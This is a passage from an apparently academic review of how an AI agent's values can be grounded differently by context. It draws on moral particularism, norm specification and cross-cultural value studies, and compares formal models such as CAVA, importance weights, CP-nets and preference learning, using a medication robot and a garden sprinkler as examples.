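These explanations lead to different conclusions if the patient with dementia would swallow the pill just as safely from a spoon as in a yoghurt. If only the facts differ, the two methods are equally good, because the patient makes no decision either way. If only the priorities differ, the robot should use the spoon, because both methods are equally safe and taking the pill openly is still better for autonomy. If the groundings differ, the robot should use the yoghurt, because that is what the patient asked for.

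A feature can even change direction. When the competent patient refuses the pill, a robot that gives in serves their autonomy. When the patient with dementia pushes the yoghurt away, a robot that gives in acts against their earlier request, so on this grounding the same response counts against autonomy. (People can reasonably disagree about whether an earlier request should bind someone who no longer remembers making it. The example assumes that the staff think it should.)

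Whether we call something a change of facts or of grounding depends on which feature we choose. If we choose "the patient said no", the grounding has changed, because a refusal counts for one patient and not for the other. Only the facts have changed if we choose the broader feature "the patient's considered wishes prevailed", which counts in the same way for both. A robot can't avoid a second grounding by using the broader feature, because it can't observe considered wishes directly. It can hear a refusal or look up a request in a file, but which of these is a good guide to the patient's wishes depends on the patient, so the more measurable we make the features, the more often we need to change them.

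### Reasons that reverse

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. He argues that this holds in every area of thought. In his book *Ethics without Principles*, he adds a similar holism about value.

In one of his examples, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. The drug removes the original reason entirely rather than just weakening it. Reasons for action can also reverse. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private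 life.

Not all such examples involve a change of grounding. Breaking a law in protest may draw attention to a bad law, which ordinary law-breaking doesn't do, so we could say the facts are different. Dancy also argues that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this doesn't make it a better thing to do. The act still counts as considerate, so the grounding of considerateness is the same, but being considerate no longer makes the act better.

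The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes several ways circumstances can affect a reason. The fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it. A receptive audience *enables* this reason, a gloomy mood that needs breaking *intensifies* it, and the fact that the remark is also offensive may *defeat* it. Similarly, a patient's refusal is a reason not to give the pill, and the patient's understanding of what the pill does enables that reason. If the patient has refused the same drug for years, this may intensify the reason, but if a relative has frightened the patient into refusing, this may defeat it.

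Changing a value's priority is different from changing its grounding. If safety outweighs a refusal, only the priority has changed. The refusal still counts, so the robot should look for the least intrusive way of giving the pill. If something defeats the refusal, the grounding has changed and the refusal no longer counts as a reason.

### A fuller principle

Philosophers who think that morality depends on principles, known as *generalists*, can reply that Dancy's examples only show that the principles are too short. If a promise to do something immoral gives you no reason to do it, the principle should be that you have a reason to do what you promised unless it's immoral. If promises made under duress don't count either, we add that condition. Eventually we may reach a principle with no exceptions. For the two patients, the fuller principle could be that a refusal counts towards autonomy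 if the patient understands it, and that an earlier request counts if the patient doesn't.

Dancy answers that the added conditions aren't part of the reason. The promise itself is the reason to keep it, and the absence of duress only enables it to be one. The long principle therefore guarantees that a reason is present, and Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee. Generalists such as Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen accept that reasons can vary but point out that they may vary according to rules. Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act if and only if it is consistent with the moral law. That is a principle, even though it lets the same feature count in some cases and not in others.

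Dancy responds that if holism is true, any exceptionless principles would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same as being a pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that pleasure counts only when it isn't malicious.

Cullity and Holton, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a middle position called *weak particularism*, on which some features count for an act in some situations and against it in others, while other features always count the same way. A modeller who accepts this could let the effect of a refusal depend on the patient, but always count pain against an act.

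For a fixed list of situations, the dispute makes little difference to a programmer. "Use the choice at lunch if the patient is competent and the earlier request if not" is both a single principle and a rule for switching between two groundings. The dispute matters more in situations nobody has listed, such as when a normally competent patient is confused for a few hours after an operation. A generalist would apply the principle, so the robot would follow the earlier request. Dancy thinks earlier cases only suggest what may matter in a new one, so someone has to examine the new case itself. It might be better to wait until the confusion passes, an option the principle doesn't mention.

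McKeever and Ridge argue that people can judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of features, enablers and defeaters behave in regular ways. Others reply that moral skill may fail in completely new circumstances. A robot can allow for both possibilities by applying its rules in familiar situations and asking a carer in unfamiliar ones, provided it can tell the two kinds of situation apart.

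Particularists like Dancy hold that no finite formula turns all the reasons in a case into a verdict. Selim Berker argues that this makes it unclear what it means for a feature to "count in favour" of an act. A model that adds up weighted features uses such a formula, so it is compatible with the view that features vary with the situation, but not with the claim that no such formula exists.

### Making a norm specific

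In a 1990 article, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*, the philosopher Henry Richardson proposes that when norms conflict, or when it is unclear what one of them requires, we can *specify* them by adding details such as when, how and to whom they apply. He offers this as an alternative both to balancing the norms against each other and to deducing what to do from them as fixed premises.

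Suppose the robot has the norms "respect the patient's decisions" and "make sure the patient gets the medicine". They conflict whenever a patient refuses. If we balance them, we leave both as they are and ask which matters more at this lunch. If we specify them, we might replace the first norm with "respect the decisions that patients make while they understand what is at stake, and otherwise follow what they decided earlier". Hiding the pill from the patient who had earlier asked for this then no longer violates that norm. The conflict over the competent patient remains, but we could resolve it by specifying the second norm as "make sure patients get the medicine they have agreed to".

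Balancing settles the priority between two values, while specification changes the grounding of at least one of them. People can use specification to disguise a priority. For example, "Respect refusals unless missing the dose would be dangerous" is worded as a more specific norm about autonomy, but the added condition comes from safety. A robot with this norm would override a competent patient's refusal of a vital drug and record no loss of autonomy. It would be more honest to record the loss and add that safety outweighed it. One check is whether the condition would make sense if autonomy were the only value considered. The condition about danger fails this check, but "while they understand what is at stake" passes, because a choice that you don't understand is hardly your own.

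Who specifies a value also matters. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that guidelines for AI often describe values vaguely, which leaves developers to interpret them. In Richardson's later work, as Cruft (2023) describes it in *Moral powers and the moral community*, the people concerned start the process. Two people work out together how to respect a right that one of them holds but whose content is not yet settled. Others come to accept their solution, and eventually the moral community as a whole ratifies it. On this model, a patient and a carer would agree on what to do about future refusals before a programmer wrote anything down.

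### Evidence that priorities change

Psychologists and computer scientists have found good evidence that people's value priorities depend on the situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compared people's answers to a questionnaire about Schwartz's ten values with the values they selected and ranked in concrete situations. The answers only weakly predicted the rankings. On average, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions of law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but much less in personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

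A preliminary study, *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (2021), asked users of health apps about their values in general and in the context of such apps. Some users ranked the same values in a different order, and others chose completely different values.

Neither result shows that groundings change. People may give conformity more weight in legal questions while meaning the same thing by it everywhere. In the 2026 study, a language model also translated everyone's chosen values into Schwartz's ten categories, which would hide many differences in meaning.

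### Typical and atypical examples of equality

Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009), in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally*, studied how people apply an abstract value to a particular situation. They call a concrete case of a value an *instantiation*. In their first experiment, some students spent seven minutes listing reasons why equality matters when choosing between a man and a woman for a senior job. Others did the same for a choice between a right-handed and a left-handed candidate, a less typical instantiation of equality. A control group listed reasons for liking their favourite drink. Everyone then rated how important equality was to them.

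In what seemed to be a separate study, the students were randomly assigned to a red or a blue team and divided points between future members of both teams. They had a reason to favour their own team, because their starting score in a quiz would depend on how many points their team gave its own members. The researchers measured favouritism by subtracting the points each student gave the other team from the points they gave their own, so 0 means equal treatment and 72 is the maximum favouritism.

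Later experiments replaced the lists of reasons with short stories about job interviews that unintentionally disadvantaged one candidate or group. In one story, women in heels had to give presentations on cobblestones. The table shows the average favouritism in each group.

| Experiment | People | After a typical example | After an atypical example | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 34.27 (sex) | 53.57 (handedness) | 54.87 |
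| 2 | 60 | 13.36 (sex) | 30.35 (handedness) | 43.44 |
| 3 | 60 | 27.00 (race) | 51.85 (an eye patch) | 53.20 |
| 4 | 77 | 22.55 (race) | 35.57 (handedness) | none |

People were fairer after a typical example in all four experiments, although neither example had anything to do with red and blue teams. The examples didn't significantly change how important people said equality was. In the first experiment, the average ratings were 5.83, 5.57 and 5.50 on a scale from −1 to 7. Nearly all of another 20 students considered each kind of discrimination unacceptable.

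In the fourth experiment, Maio and colleagues also asked people what they had been trying to achieve when they divided the points. Those who had read the typical example cared less about their own success and team, relative to equality (4.71 against 6.17 on a scale from 0 to 10). This difference statistically accounted for the whole effect on the points. Maio and colleagues conclude that a typical example makes people more likely to see the next situation as one that calls for equality.

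That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect. People reported their goals after dividing the points, so they may have inferred their goals from what they had just done. When Maio and colleagues controlled for how people had divided the points, the effect on goals remained, but only just. About half the people in each group mentioned fairness when explaining their choices, so many of those who read the atypical example had noticed that equality was relevant.

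In the experiments, context changed whether people acted on equality, or how much weight they gave it at that moment, even though its general importance stayed the same. The experiments don't show that the grounding of equality changed, because equal points were the most equal division in every group and nothing suggests that anyone thought otherwise. Maio and colleagues argue that there is no rational justification for treating a team differently because of a story about left-handed candidates. If they are right, a robot that learns from people's behaviour shouldn't copy every effect of context it finds.

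### Examples from Brazil, India and the United Kingdom

Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, studied which examples people associate with a value. They asked 630 people, mostly students, in one region each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe typical situations in which a value matters. Each person answered for only four of the 23 Schwartz values studied, so most values had 25 to 40 respondents per country.

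People in the same country rarely gave the same examples of a value. Across all 23 values, only seven examples in Brazil, seven in the United Kingdom and none in India were mentioned by at least half of the country's respondents. The share of respondents mentioning an example differed by more than 50 percentage points between countries in only two cases. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilian respondents mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of Indian respondents. For creativity, 57% of British respondents mentioned art, compared with 6% of Indian respondents.

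Some smaller differences reflect local conditions. Indians mentioned caste when discussing equality, and Brazilians mentioned electric fences when discussing family security. Brazilians also mentioned saving water as a way to protect the environment more often than the British did, and north-eastern Brazil is much drier than Wales. These differences could come from local conditions alone, even if people in each place judge actions by the same standard. Saving water, for example, does more good where water is scarce.

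People may recognise an example of a value even if they wouldn't think of it themselves, so Hanel and colleagues ran a second study with 677 people in Brazil and the United Kingdom. They left out India because many of the Indian answers, written in English, had been hard to interpret. Participants read an example and chose which of six values it promoted most. The researchers counted a match as correct if significantly more people chose the original value than any other answer. Brazilians correctly matched 94 of 138 examples, and the British 110 of 137. For instance, British participants recognised saving water as protecting the environment, even though few had mentioned it in the first study.

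Brazilian and British participants differed strongly on only five examples. "Living your own life and not following the crowd" meant self-discipline to 84% of the Brazilians and freedom to 83% of the British. The Brazilians associated travelling with pleasure, while the British associated it with freedom. These answers are closer to evidence about grounding because they concern which acts count towards which value. But participants could choose only one value, so a Brazilian who chose self-discipline may have thought that living your own life also promotes freedom.

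The studies provide even less evidence about direction, because nobody had to judge whether an act was good or bad for a value. Hanel and colleagues mention a more relevant earlier finding, that people in Turkey valued equality as much as people in other European countries but supported gender equality less. In most of those other countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, while in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative. This suggests that many people in Turkey didn't count gender equality towards equality, although a correlation can't rule out that they did but gave more weight to another value, such as tradition.

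If a designer gave a robot one grounding of equality for Brazil and another for the United Kingdom, many people in both countries would disagree with the one chosen for them, because views vary within each country. Nationality is too coarse a description of the context. The two communities that used uHelp had a better reason for different groundings, since their members needed different kinds of help.

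### Lists of values for a single context

In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) propose using a separate list of values for each context. They define a *context-specific value* as one that is applicable and defined within a particular context, so the definition covers both which values are relevant and what they mean. For example, privacy is relevant to social media, where they take it to mean control over how others collect, process and spread information about you. This is a choice of grounding, because privacy can also mean that nobody intrudes on your solitude. Context can also change the priority of values. In their other example, someone may usually put freedom above safety but reverse this in a pandemic.

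Their method, Axies, helps people identify such values in written opinions. Each annotator reads one opinion at a time and notes the values behind it, while a program selects opinions that differ as much as possible from those the group has already seen. The annotators then merge their lists and give each value a name, keywords and a goal. The value mental health, for instance, has the keywords "loneliness", "quality of life" and "stress". The annotators also check each value against Schwartz's features of a value, but they leave out the requirement that values transcend situations.

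Liscio and colleagues tested the method on opinions from the Netherlands, 59,461 about lifting Covid restrictions and 3,221 about a municipality's energy policy. There were two groups of three annotators, and each group produced a list of values for each context. The Covid lists included mental health, safety and autonomy, and the energy lists included landscape preservation and energy independence.

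Two policy experts then rated how useful it would be to know citizens' preferences about each value. They rated the Covid values above the energy values and Schwartz's general values for Covid policy, and preferred the energy values for energy policy. In a further experiment, 72 online workers used the lists to label 100 opinions from each context. They applied the context-specific values more often than Schwartz's and agreed with each other more when using them, although agreement was low for every list. The general values' one advantage was that people found them clearer than the energy values.

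The comparison somewhat favours the new lists, because the annotators derived them from the same collections of opinions that the workers later labelled. The six annotators and two experts were also all highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands. Still, the results support using more specific terms when asking people about a policy. A citizen can more easily say whether they prefer energy independence or an unspoilt landscape than whether they prefer security or self-direction.

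The experiments mainly test which values are relevant in a context. They don't test priorities, because nobody had to rank the values against each other. They also don't test whether one value needs different groundings, because Liscio and colleagues didn't compare what counted towards the same value in both contexts. Their lists would make that comparison possible, since fairness appears on one of the Covid lists and one of the energy lists. Researchers could ask the same people what makes a lockdown rule fair and what makes an energy policy fair, then have them rank particular rules and policies by fairness alone.

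## How can a formal model change a value's grounding with the context?

A formal model can change a value's grounding by storing a standard description of the value, a list of edits for each context, and the conditions that trigger those edits. McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) propose a framework of this kind for software agents, called *CAVA* (Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment). Its hierarchy of values comes from van der Weide and colleagues' work. The idea that more specific contexts override more general ones comes from Gorgias, a framework for arguments whose priorities depend on the situation.

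### The parts of a CAVA model

A CAVA model has five kinds of parts:

- **Values** are abstract. One of them, the *root value*, sits at the top and stands for everything the agent cares about.
- **Features** are measurable, and each has a set of possible states.
- **Options** are the agent's choices. Each option leads to exactly one state of every feature.
- **Influences** are arrows from features to values and from values to more abstract values. They never form a loop.
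- **Perspectives** are partial orders. A perspective can order the states of a feature from the standpoint of a value, or order the features or values that influence a value.

A value's grounding consists of the features that influence it and the orderings of those features' states. The ordering at the root is the agent's value system.

McKinlay and colleagues use the example of an automatic garden sprinkler with two values, functioning and conservation. Functioning depends on whether the garden is watered, and a watered garden is better. Conservation depends on how much water the sprinkler uses, and using none is better than using some. The sprinkler can activate or stay off. At the root, functioning comes before conservation.

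### Arguments for and against activating

An argument in CAVA consists of an option, a feature and a path of influences from that feature to the root. The sprinkler has four:

| Argument | Option | Result in dry weather | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | activate | garden watered | functioning |
| A2 | stay off | garden not watered | functioning |
| A3 | activate | some water used | conservation |
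| A4 | stay off | no water used | conservation |

CAVA builds an argument for every combination, including bad ones such as A2 and A3, and then eliminates the weak ones. One argument attacks another if their paths meet at a value with a relevant ordering that doesn't favour the second argument. If the paths meet at several values, we start with the least abstract, and the first ordering that favours the second argument stops the attack. An argument is *acceptable* if it attacks every argument that attacks it.

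In dry weather, A1 attacks A2 because a watered garden is better for functioning. A1 also attacks A4 because functioning comes before conservation. Neither A2 nor A4 can attack A1. A4 attacks A3 because using no water is better for conservation. Only A1 is acceptable, so the sprinkler should activate.

Several arguments can be acceptable at once, so CAVA distinguishes two levels of support for an option. An option is *credulously acceptable* if at least one acceptable argument supports it. It is *sceptically acceptable* if every acceptable argument for another option would still be acceptable with this option substituted for the other. McKinlay and colleagues describe a credulously acceptable option as worth considering and a sceptically acceptable one as ideal. In dry weather, activating is acceptable in both senses.

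### What changes when it rains

A *context* in CAVA is a pair (Δ, R). R is a set of conditions, and the context is active when all of them are true. Δ lists the parts to add to or remove from the model. The *default context* has no conditions, so it is always active, and it contains the standard model. One context *refines* another if it has all of the other's conditions and at least one more. If the two conflict, the refining context takes precedence.

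The rain context has one condition, that it is raining. It adds the fact that the garden ends up watered even if the sprinkler stays off, and it removes the priority of functioning over conservation. A1 and A2 now tie, because both options lead to a watered garden. A4 still defeats A3, and A1 no longer attacks A4. This makes A1, A2 and A4 acceptable. Activating is credulously acceptable because of A1, but only staying off is sceptically acceptable, so the sprinkler should stay off. (McKinlay and colleagues write that A1 doesn't attack A2 in the rain. By their definition a tie makes the two attack each other, but both are acceptable either way.)

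The new fact that the garden gets watered anyway is not enough to keep the sprinkler off. If we keep the priority of functioning, A1 still defeats A4, even though functioning no longer favours either option. Only A1 and A2 are then acceptable, and both options are sceptically acceptable, so the model is indifferent between wasting water and saving it. A priority in CAVA stops the lower value from having any effect, whereas the carer who put safety first could still use autonomy to break ties. The modeller therefore has to foresee such ties and write a context that drops the priority, and then write another context for a garden that is still wet from yesterday's rain.

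The rain context makes two of the three kinds of contextual change described in the last section. It changes a fact and drops a priority, but it doesn't change either value's grounding. A watered garden is still better for functioning than a dry one, and using no water is still better for conservation.

### A garden where the grounding changes

Suppose the sprinkler waters a bed of cacti, and functioning means giving the plants what they need. Cacti rest in winter, and watering them then can rot their roots. We can write a winter context that keeps the same feature but reverses its direction, replacing "watered is better than dry" with "dry is better than watered". Activating still waters the bed, and functioning still comes before conservation. But A2 now defeats A1, so the sprinkler stays off.

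A context can also replace the feature that a value depends on. When the sprinkler draws on a full rain barrel, conservation might depend on how much mains water it uses instead of its total water use. This takes more work because we have to add the new feature, its possible states, its influence on conservation, its ordering and its state under each of the two options. That makes six additions, and we also have to remove the six matching items for the old feature.

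Contexts that don't conflict combine without a separate rule for each combination. If it rains in winter, the rain context supplies the fact that the bed gets wet either way, and the winter context supplies the ordering. Functioning doesn't distinguish between the options and the priority no longer applies, so the sprinkler stays off on grounds of conservation.

### Changing the weights instead

In Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomies, a context changes only the importance of each property. For the cacti, we could list "the bed is watered" and "the bed is dry" as separate properties. The first would have a weight of 1 in the growing season and 0 in winter, and the second would have the opposite weights. This changes the grounding as effectively as CAVA does.

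It works less well if the taxonomy contains only "the bed is watered". A weight of −1 in winter correctly ranks a dry bed (0) above a watered one (−1). But a value's importance is the average importance of the nodes below it, so functioning would also get −1, which wrongly implies that the gardener opposes functioning every winter.

McKinlay and colleagues argue that CAVA goes further than Osman and d'Inverno's model because it can change which values and features the agent considers. Osman and d'Inverno's model can do much of this too, since a weight of 0 removes a property for most purposes and a new context can first add properties to the general taxonomy. CAVA's clearer advantages are that it can reverse an ordering directly, has explicit conditions for each context and has a rule for combining contexts. However, weights can express degrees. CAVA can put functioning before conservation,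 but it can't represent that a little wasted water matters less than a lot of damage.

Two newer models also adjust weights. In the first, from *Accounting for Context* (June 2026), an agent divides its confidence among several moral theories. The paper defines a context as a list of functions, each of which assigns a number above 0 and at most 1 to every pair of an action and a theory. One of its methods multiplies the agent's initial confidence in a theory by all the numbers for that theory and the action being considered. With an initial confidence of 0.6 and two factors of 0.5, the result is 0.15. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so contexts can't block each other, but no context can rule a theory out completely because every number is above 0.

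In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the context activates each of Schwartz's ten values to some degree, and the agent's action depends on both the context and these activations. The same activations can therefore lead to different actions in different contexts. But the activations don't show what each value required in a given context, so someone who disagrees with the action can't find the grounding behind it.

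### Conditional preferences

A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, stores preferences of the form "if c, prefer x to y, all else being equal". In an example from Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. The diner also prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. These statements are enough to rank all four dinners:

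fish soup, white wine ≻ fish soup, red wine ≻ vegetable soup, red wine ≻ vegetable soup, white wine

The second dinner has the wrong wine and the third has the wrong soup. The soup therefore matters more than the wine, although the diner never said so. In general, a preference matters more than the preferences that depend on it.

For the cacti, functioning needs a table with two rows: prefer a watered bed in the growing season, and a dry one in winter. Such a table is the most direct way to write a grounding that depends on context. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) applies CP-nets to norms about what to do after someone has broken another norm.

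There is a trap, though. The season is itself a variable in the network, so the modeller also has to order the seasons. It seems natural to make them equally good, since the sprinkler can't choose the season. But the preferences then form a cycle:

growing season, watered ≻ growing season, dry ∼ winter, dry ≻ winter, watered ∼ growing season, watered

Boutilier and colleagues show that no ranking can satisfy a network of this form. We can avoid the problem by comparing outcomes only within the same season. Their method for finding the best outcome already does something similar. It takes some variables as given and sets each of the others to its best value in turn, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

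A CP-net also can't rank functioning above conservation. If a watered garden is better than a dry one and using no water is better than using some, all else being equal, the network doesn't rank a watered garden with some water use against a dry garden with none. The sprinkler faces this choice in dry weather. A CP-net is therefore better suited to representing the grounding of one value than to representing a whole value system.

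In a CP-net, a network of conditional preferences, comparing two given outcomes can be much harder than finding the best one. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that this comparison is PSPACE-complete if preferences may depend on each other in a loop, and that checking such a network for contradictions is equally hard. Networks without loops or ties are always consistent, but they can't represent some simple tastes, such as those of a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white.

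### What each design costs

The designs differ most in how much a modeller has to write when several circumstances matter:

| | Importance weights | CAVA | CP-nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a context does | gives each property a new weight | adds, removes or replaces parts | selects a row of a table |
| Work for k yes-or-no circumstances | up to 2ᵏ sets of weights | k sets of edits, if none conflict | up to 2ᵏ rows for each feature |
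| Degrees of importance | yes | no | no |
| Priority between values | only through the weights | yes, but without breaking ties | no |

If a feature depends on ten circumstances, its full CP-net table has 1,024 rows, while CAVA needs ten sets of edits. Goldsmith and colleagues use rules with logical conditions, which can be much shorter than a full table. For instance, a single rule can cover every row in which it is winter.

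This comparison covers what the definitions allow, not how well the designs work in practice. CAVA has no software implementation yet, and McKinlay and colleagues apply it only to the sprinkler. CP-nets have had some practical use. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses one to decide how to arrange a patient's scans and notes on a screen.

### When two contexts conflict

Suppose the gardener sows cactus seedlings, which need moisture even in winter. One context has the condition "winter" and makes dry better than watered. The other has the condition "seedlings" and makes watered better than dry. Both contexts are active when there are seedlings in winter, and neither refines the other. In CAVA, we can combine a set of contexts only if, in every conflicting pair, one refines the other. We therefore get no combined model and no recommendation.

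Adding a third context with both conditions would specify what to do about seedlings in winter, but the set would still be invalid under the printed definition because the first two contexts would still conflict. We could give those two contexts conditions that exclude each other, such as "winter and no seedlings", but then we could no longer write each context separately. It would be better to change the definition so that it allows a conflict between two contexts if a third active context refines both and resolves the conflict.

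Even a valid set of contexts can give the wrong result. Suppose a dry bed is preferred in the context "winter" and a watered one in "winter and seedlings", while "seedlings and night" only adds pump noise as a feature. On a winter night with seedlings, all three are active. CAVA adds contexts one at a time and merges their conditions. If we start with "winter" and "seedlings and night", the merged context has the conditions winter, seedlings and night. CAVA then treats "winter and seedlings" as more general than the merged context, so the preference for a dry bed overrides the preference for a watered one and the seedlings stay dry. Adding the contexts with the most conditions first avoids this. McKinlay and colleagues state that a workable order always exists, but their definition doesn't require adding contexts in this order.

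CAVA also compares lists of conditions without considering their meaning. "Below 0°C" is more specific than "below 5°C", but in CAVA a context with only the first condition doesn't refine one with only the second. Padgham and Singh (2013), in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, handle this better. They study agents that choose among ready-made plans. Each plan has a default score and other scores that apply under stated conditions. If one true condition logically implies another, only the more specific one counts.

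When neither condition implies the other, Padgham and Singh either add the scores or take the highest. In their example, a plan to fly scores 7 with a highly rated airline and −10 during a volcanic ash warning, while a plan to take the train has a default score of 3. If both flight conditions are true, flying scores −3 when the scores are added and 7 when the highest is used. On a long journey, the agent therefore takes the train under addition but flies despite the ash warning under the maximum. Combining scores always gives an answer, but it can obscure a conflict that CAVA would reveal by failing to produce a model.

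A complete CP-net table has a row for winter with seedlings, so the modeller has to decide that case in advance. If we instead write two separate rules, "in winter prefer dry" and "with seedlings prefer watered", they contradict each other when both apply. Switching from watered to dry would then improve the outcome, and so would switching back, which makes the outcome better than itself. Goldsmith and colleagues therefore classify the whole network as inconsistent, even if the rules for every other situation don't conflict.

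If we can't resolve a conflict, we can still keep the parts of the model that aren't in dispute. Suppose the weather is dry and two contexts disagree only about whether functioning or conservation comes first. If we remove that priority, A1 and A4 are both acceptable, so each option is credulously acceptable but neither is sceptically acceptable. This is a good reason to ask the gardener.

### When the context is wrong or unforeseen

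CAVA treats each condition as simply true or false, but an agent may be unsure whether a condition holds. Suppose the sprinkler's sensor gives an 80% chance of rain. Leaving the garden dry would do 10 units of damage, while watering it in the rain would waste 1 unit. Staying off has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and activating has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The sprinkler should therefore activate, although it is probably raining. If CAVA treats "it is raining" as true, the sprinkler stays off. To avoid this, the model would need degrees of importance as well as probabilities.

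Mistakes about facts are easier to detect than mistakes about groundings. If the rain context is active by mistake, the model predicts a watered garden, and a soil sensor would show that the prediction is wrong. But if someone takes a sprinkler with a European calendar to Australia, its winter context is active in December, although it is summer there and the cacti are growing. The soil sensor correctly reports a dry bed, which the winter grounding ranks as the best possible state. Detecting this mistake requires evidence from outside that grounding, such as shrivelling plants or a complaint from the gardener.

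A model can also fail in a context that nobody foresaw. Suppose the owners hold a wedding on the lawn on a dry afternoon. None of the model's contexts covers guests, but the default context is always active, so the model recommends turning on the sprinkler. Changing the weights wouldn't help unless someone had already added a property about guests. A CP-net has a similar limit, because its "all else being equal" covers only the variables in the network.

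Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, offer a way to decide when old cases are a good guide to a new one. In their theory, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties. The context determines which properties matter, but the person's ranking of bundles stays the same. For example, a polite dinner guest, like Sen's diner, leaves the last fruit of each kind. When the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, the smell makes the guest forget about politeness and take the largest. The set of relevant properties can change only if there is a recorded difference between the contexts, so a modeller can't invent a new grounding whenever a choice doesn't fit the old one.

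They then describe several ways to predict choices in new contexts. The *cautious* method makes a prediction only if the new context offers the same bundles of properties as an earlier one, including properties of the context itself. The *courageous* method ignores circumstances that have never changed which properties matter. It is accurate if the person's reasons carry over to the new context and no new circumstance affects those reasons.

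Suppose the sprinkler records whether people are on the lawn, but nobody has been there before the wedding. The cautious method makes no prediction about the wedding, so the sprinkler can ask the owners what to do. The courageous method ignores the guests because their presence has never made a difference, so the sprinkler soaks them. If the sprinkler doesn't record people at all, even the cautious method treats the wedding as an ordinary dry afternoon.

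Recording more circumstances makes the cautious method safer but also less useful. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances have over a million combinations, so a cautious sprinkler would keep encountering new ones and asking for instructions. To ask less often, it has to treat some differences as irrelevant, and any of those differences might matter.

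## Can groundings be learned from people's judgements?

A program can learn a grounding from pairs of options, each with a judgement of which option serves a value better. It looks for a scoring rule that reproduces those judgements, so nobody has to write a formula for fairness by hand. Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this approach in three papers from 2025 and 2026, and it works well within a single setting. But in all three papers, the judgements came from rules that the researchers had written. The papers show that a program can recover a known grounding, which is easier than finding out what people mean by a value.

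### Two kinds of question

The model in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* relies on two kinds of question. One is about a single value, such as "Which of these lunches is safer for the patient?" The other is about overall preference, such as "Which do you prefer?" People can also answer either kind by saying the options are equal.

The answers about single values determine the grounding, which here means one weak order per value. The overall answers determine each person's value system, which is a weighting of the values. If S(e) and A(e) are the scores of option e for safety and autonomy, its overall score is

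w₁ · S(e) + w₂ · A(e)

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. If we asked only the overall question, we couldn't tell whether two people disagree about what is safe or about how much safety matters.

Four measures describe how well a model fits the answers. All of them range from 0 to 1.

- **Discordance** is the share of pairs on which two rankings disagree. If one ranking has a tie and the other doesn't, that counts as a disagreement.
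- **Coherence** is 1 minus the average discordance between the shared ranking for a value and each person's own answers about that value. The coherence of a whole grounding is the average over its values.
- **Representativeness** is 1 minus the average discordance between each person's overall preferences and the value system of the group they are in.
- **Conciseness** is the smallest discordance between the value systems of any two groups.

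Suppose three carers, Ines, Joel and Kim, compare Accepted, Hidden and Refused in pairs. Ines and Joel consider Accepted and Hidden equally safe, and both safer than Refused. Kim considers Accepted safer than Hidden, because a patient who doesn't know about the pill may leave some of the food. The three carers agree about autonomy.

If the shared grounding follows Ines and Joel, Kim disagrees with it on one of three pairs about safety. The coherence for safety is 1 − (0 + 0 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 8/9. For autonomy it is 1, so the grounding's overall coherence is 17/18, or about 0.94.

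Overall, everyone likes Accepted best. Ines and Kim prefer Hidden to Refused, and Joel prefers the reverse. With the scores of 1 and 0 from the first section, any weight above 0.5 on safety gives Ines and Kim's ranking, and any weight below 0.5 gives Joel's.

| Groups | Representativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together, safety above 0.5 | 8/9 | undefined |
| Ines and Kim, Joel | 1 | 1/3 |
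| Each carer alone | 1 | 0 |

The last grouping scores lower on conciseness because Ines and Kim have the same ranking and don't need separate groups. To balance the two aims, the 2025 paper maximises conciseness divided by (1 − representativeness), which is undefined for the last row. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* instead minimises (1 − representativeness) ÷ (1 + conciseness). This is 0 for the last two rows, so it can't show that the third group is unnecessary.

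### From answers to scores

To learn from the answers, the program needs a link between scores and comparisons. All three papers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that option x beats option y is

p = exp(u(x)) ÷ (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y)))

for scores u. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The program adjusts the scores until the observed answers become as probable as possible. (The two papers on societies misprint the error that the program minimises. It should contain log p when x wins and log(1 − p) when y wins, but they print log p in both places, so the answer would make no difference. The paper on single agents has the correct formula.)

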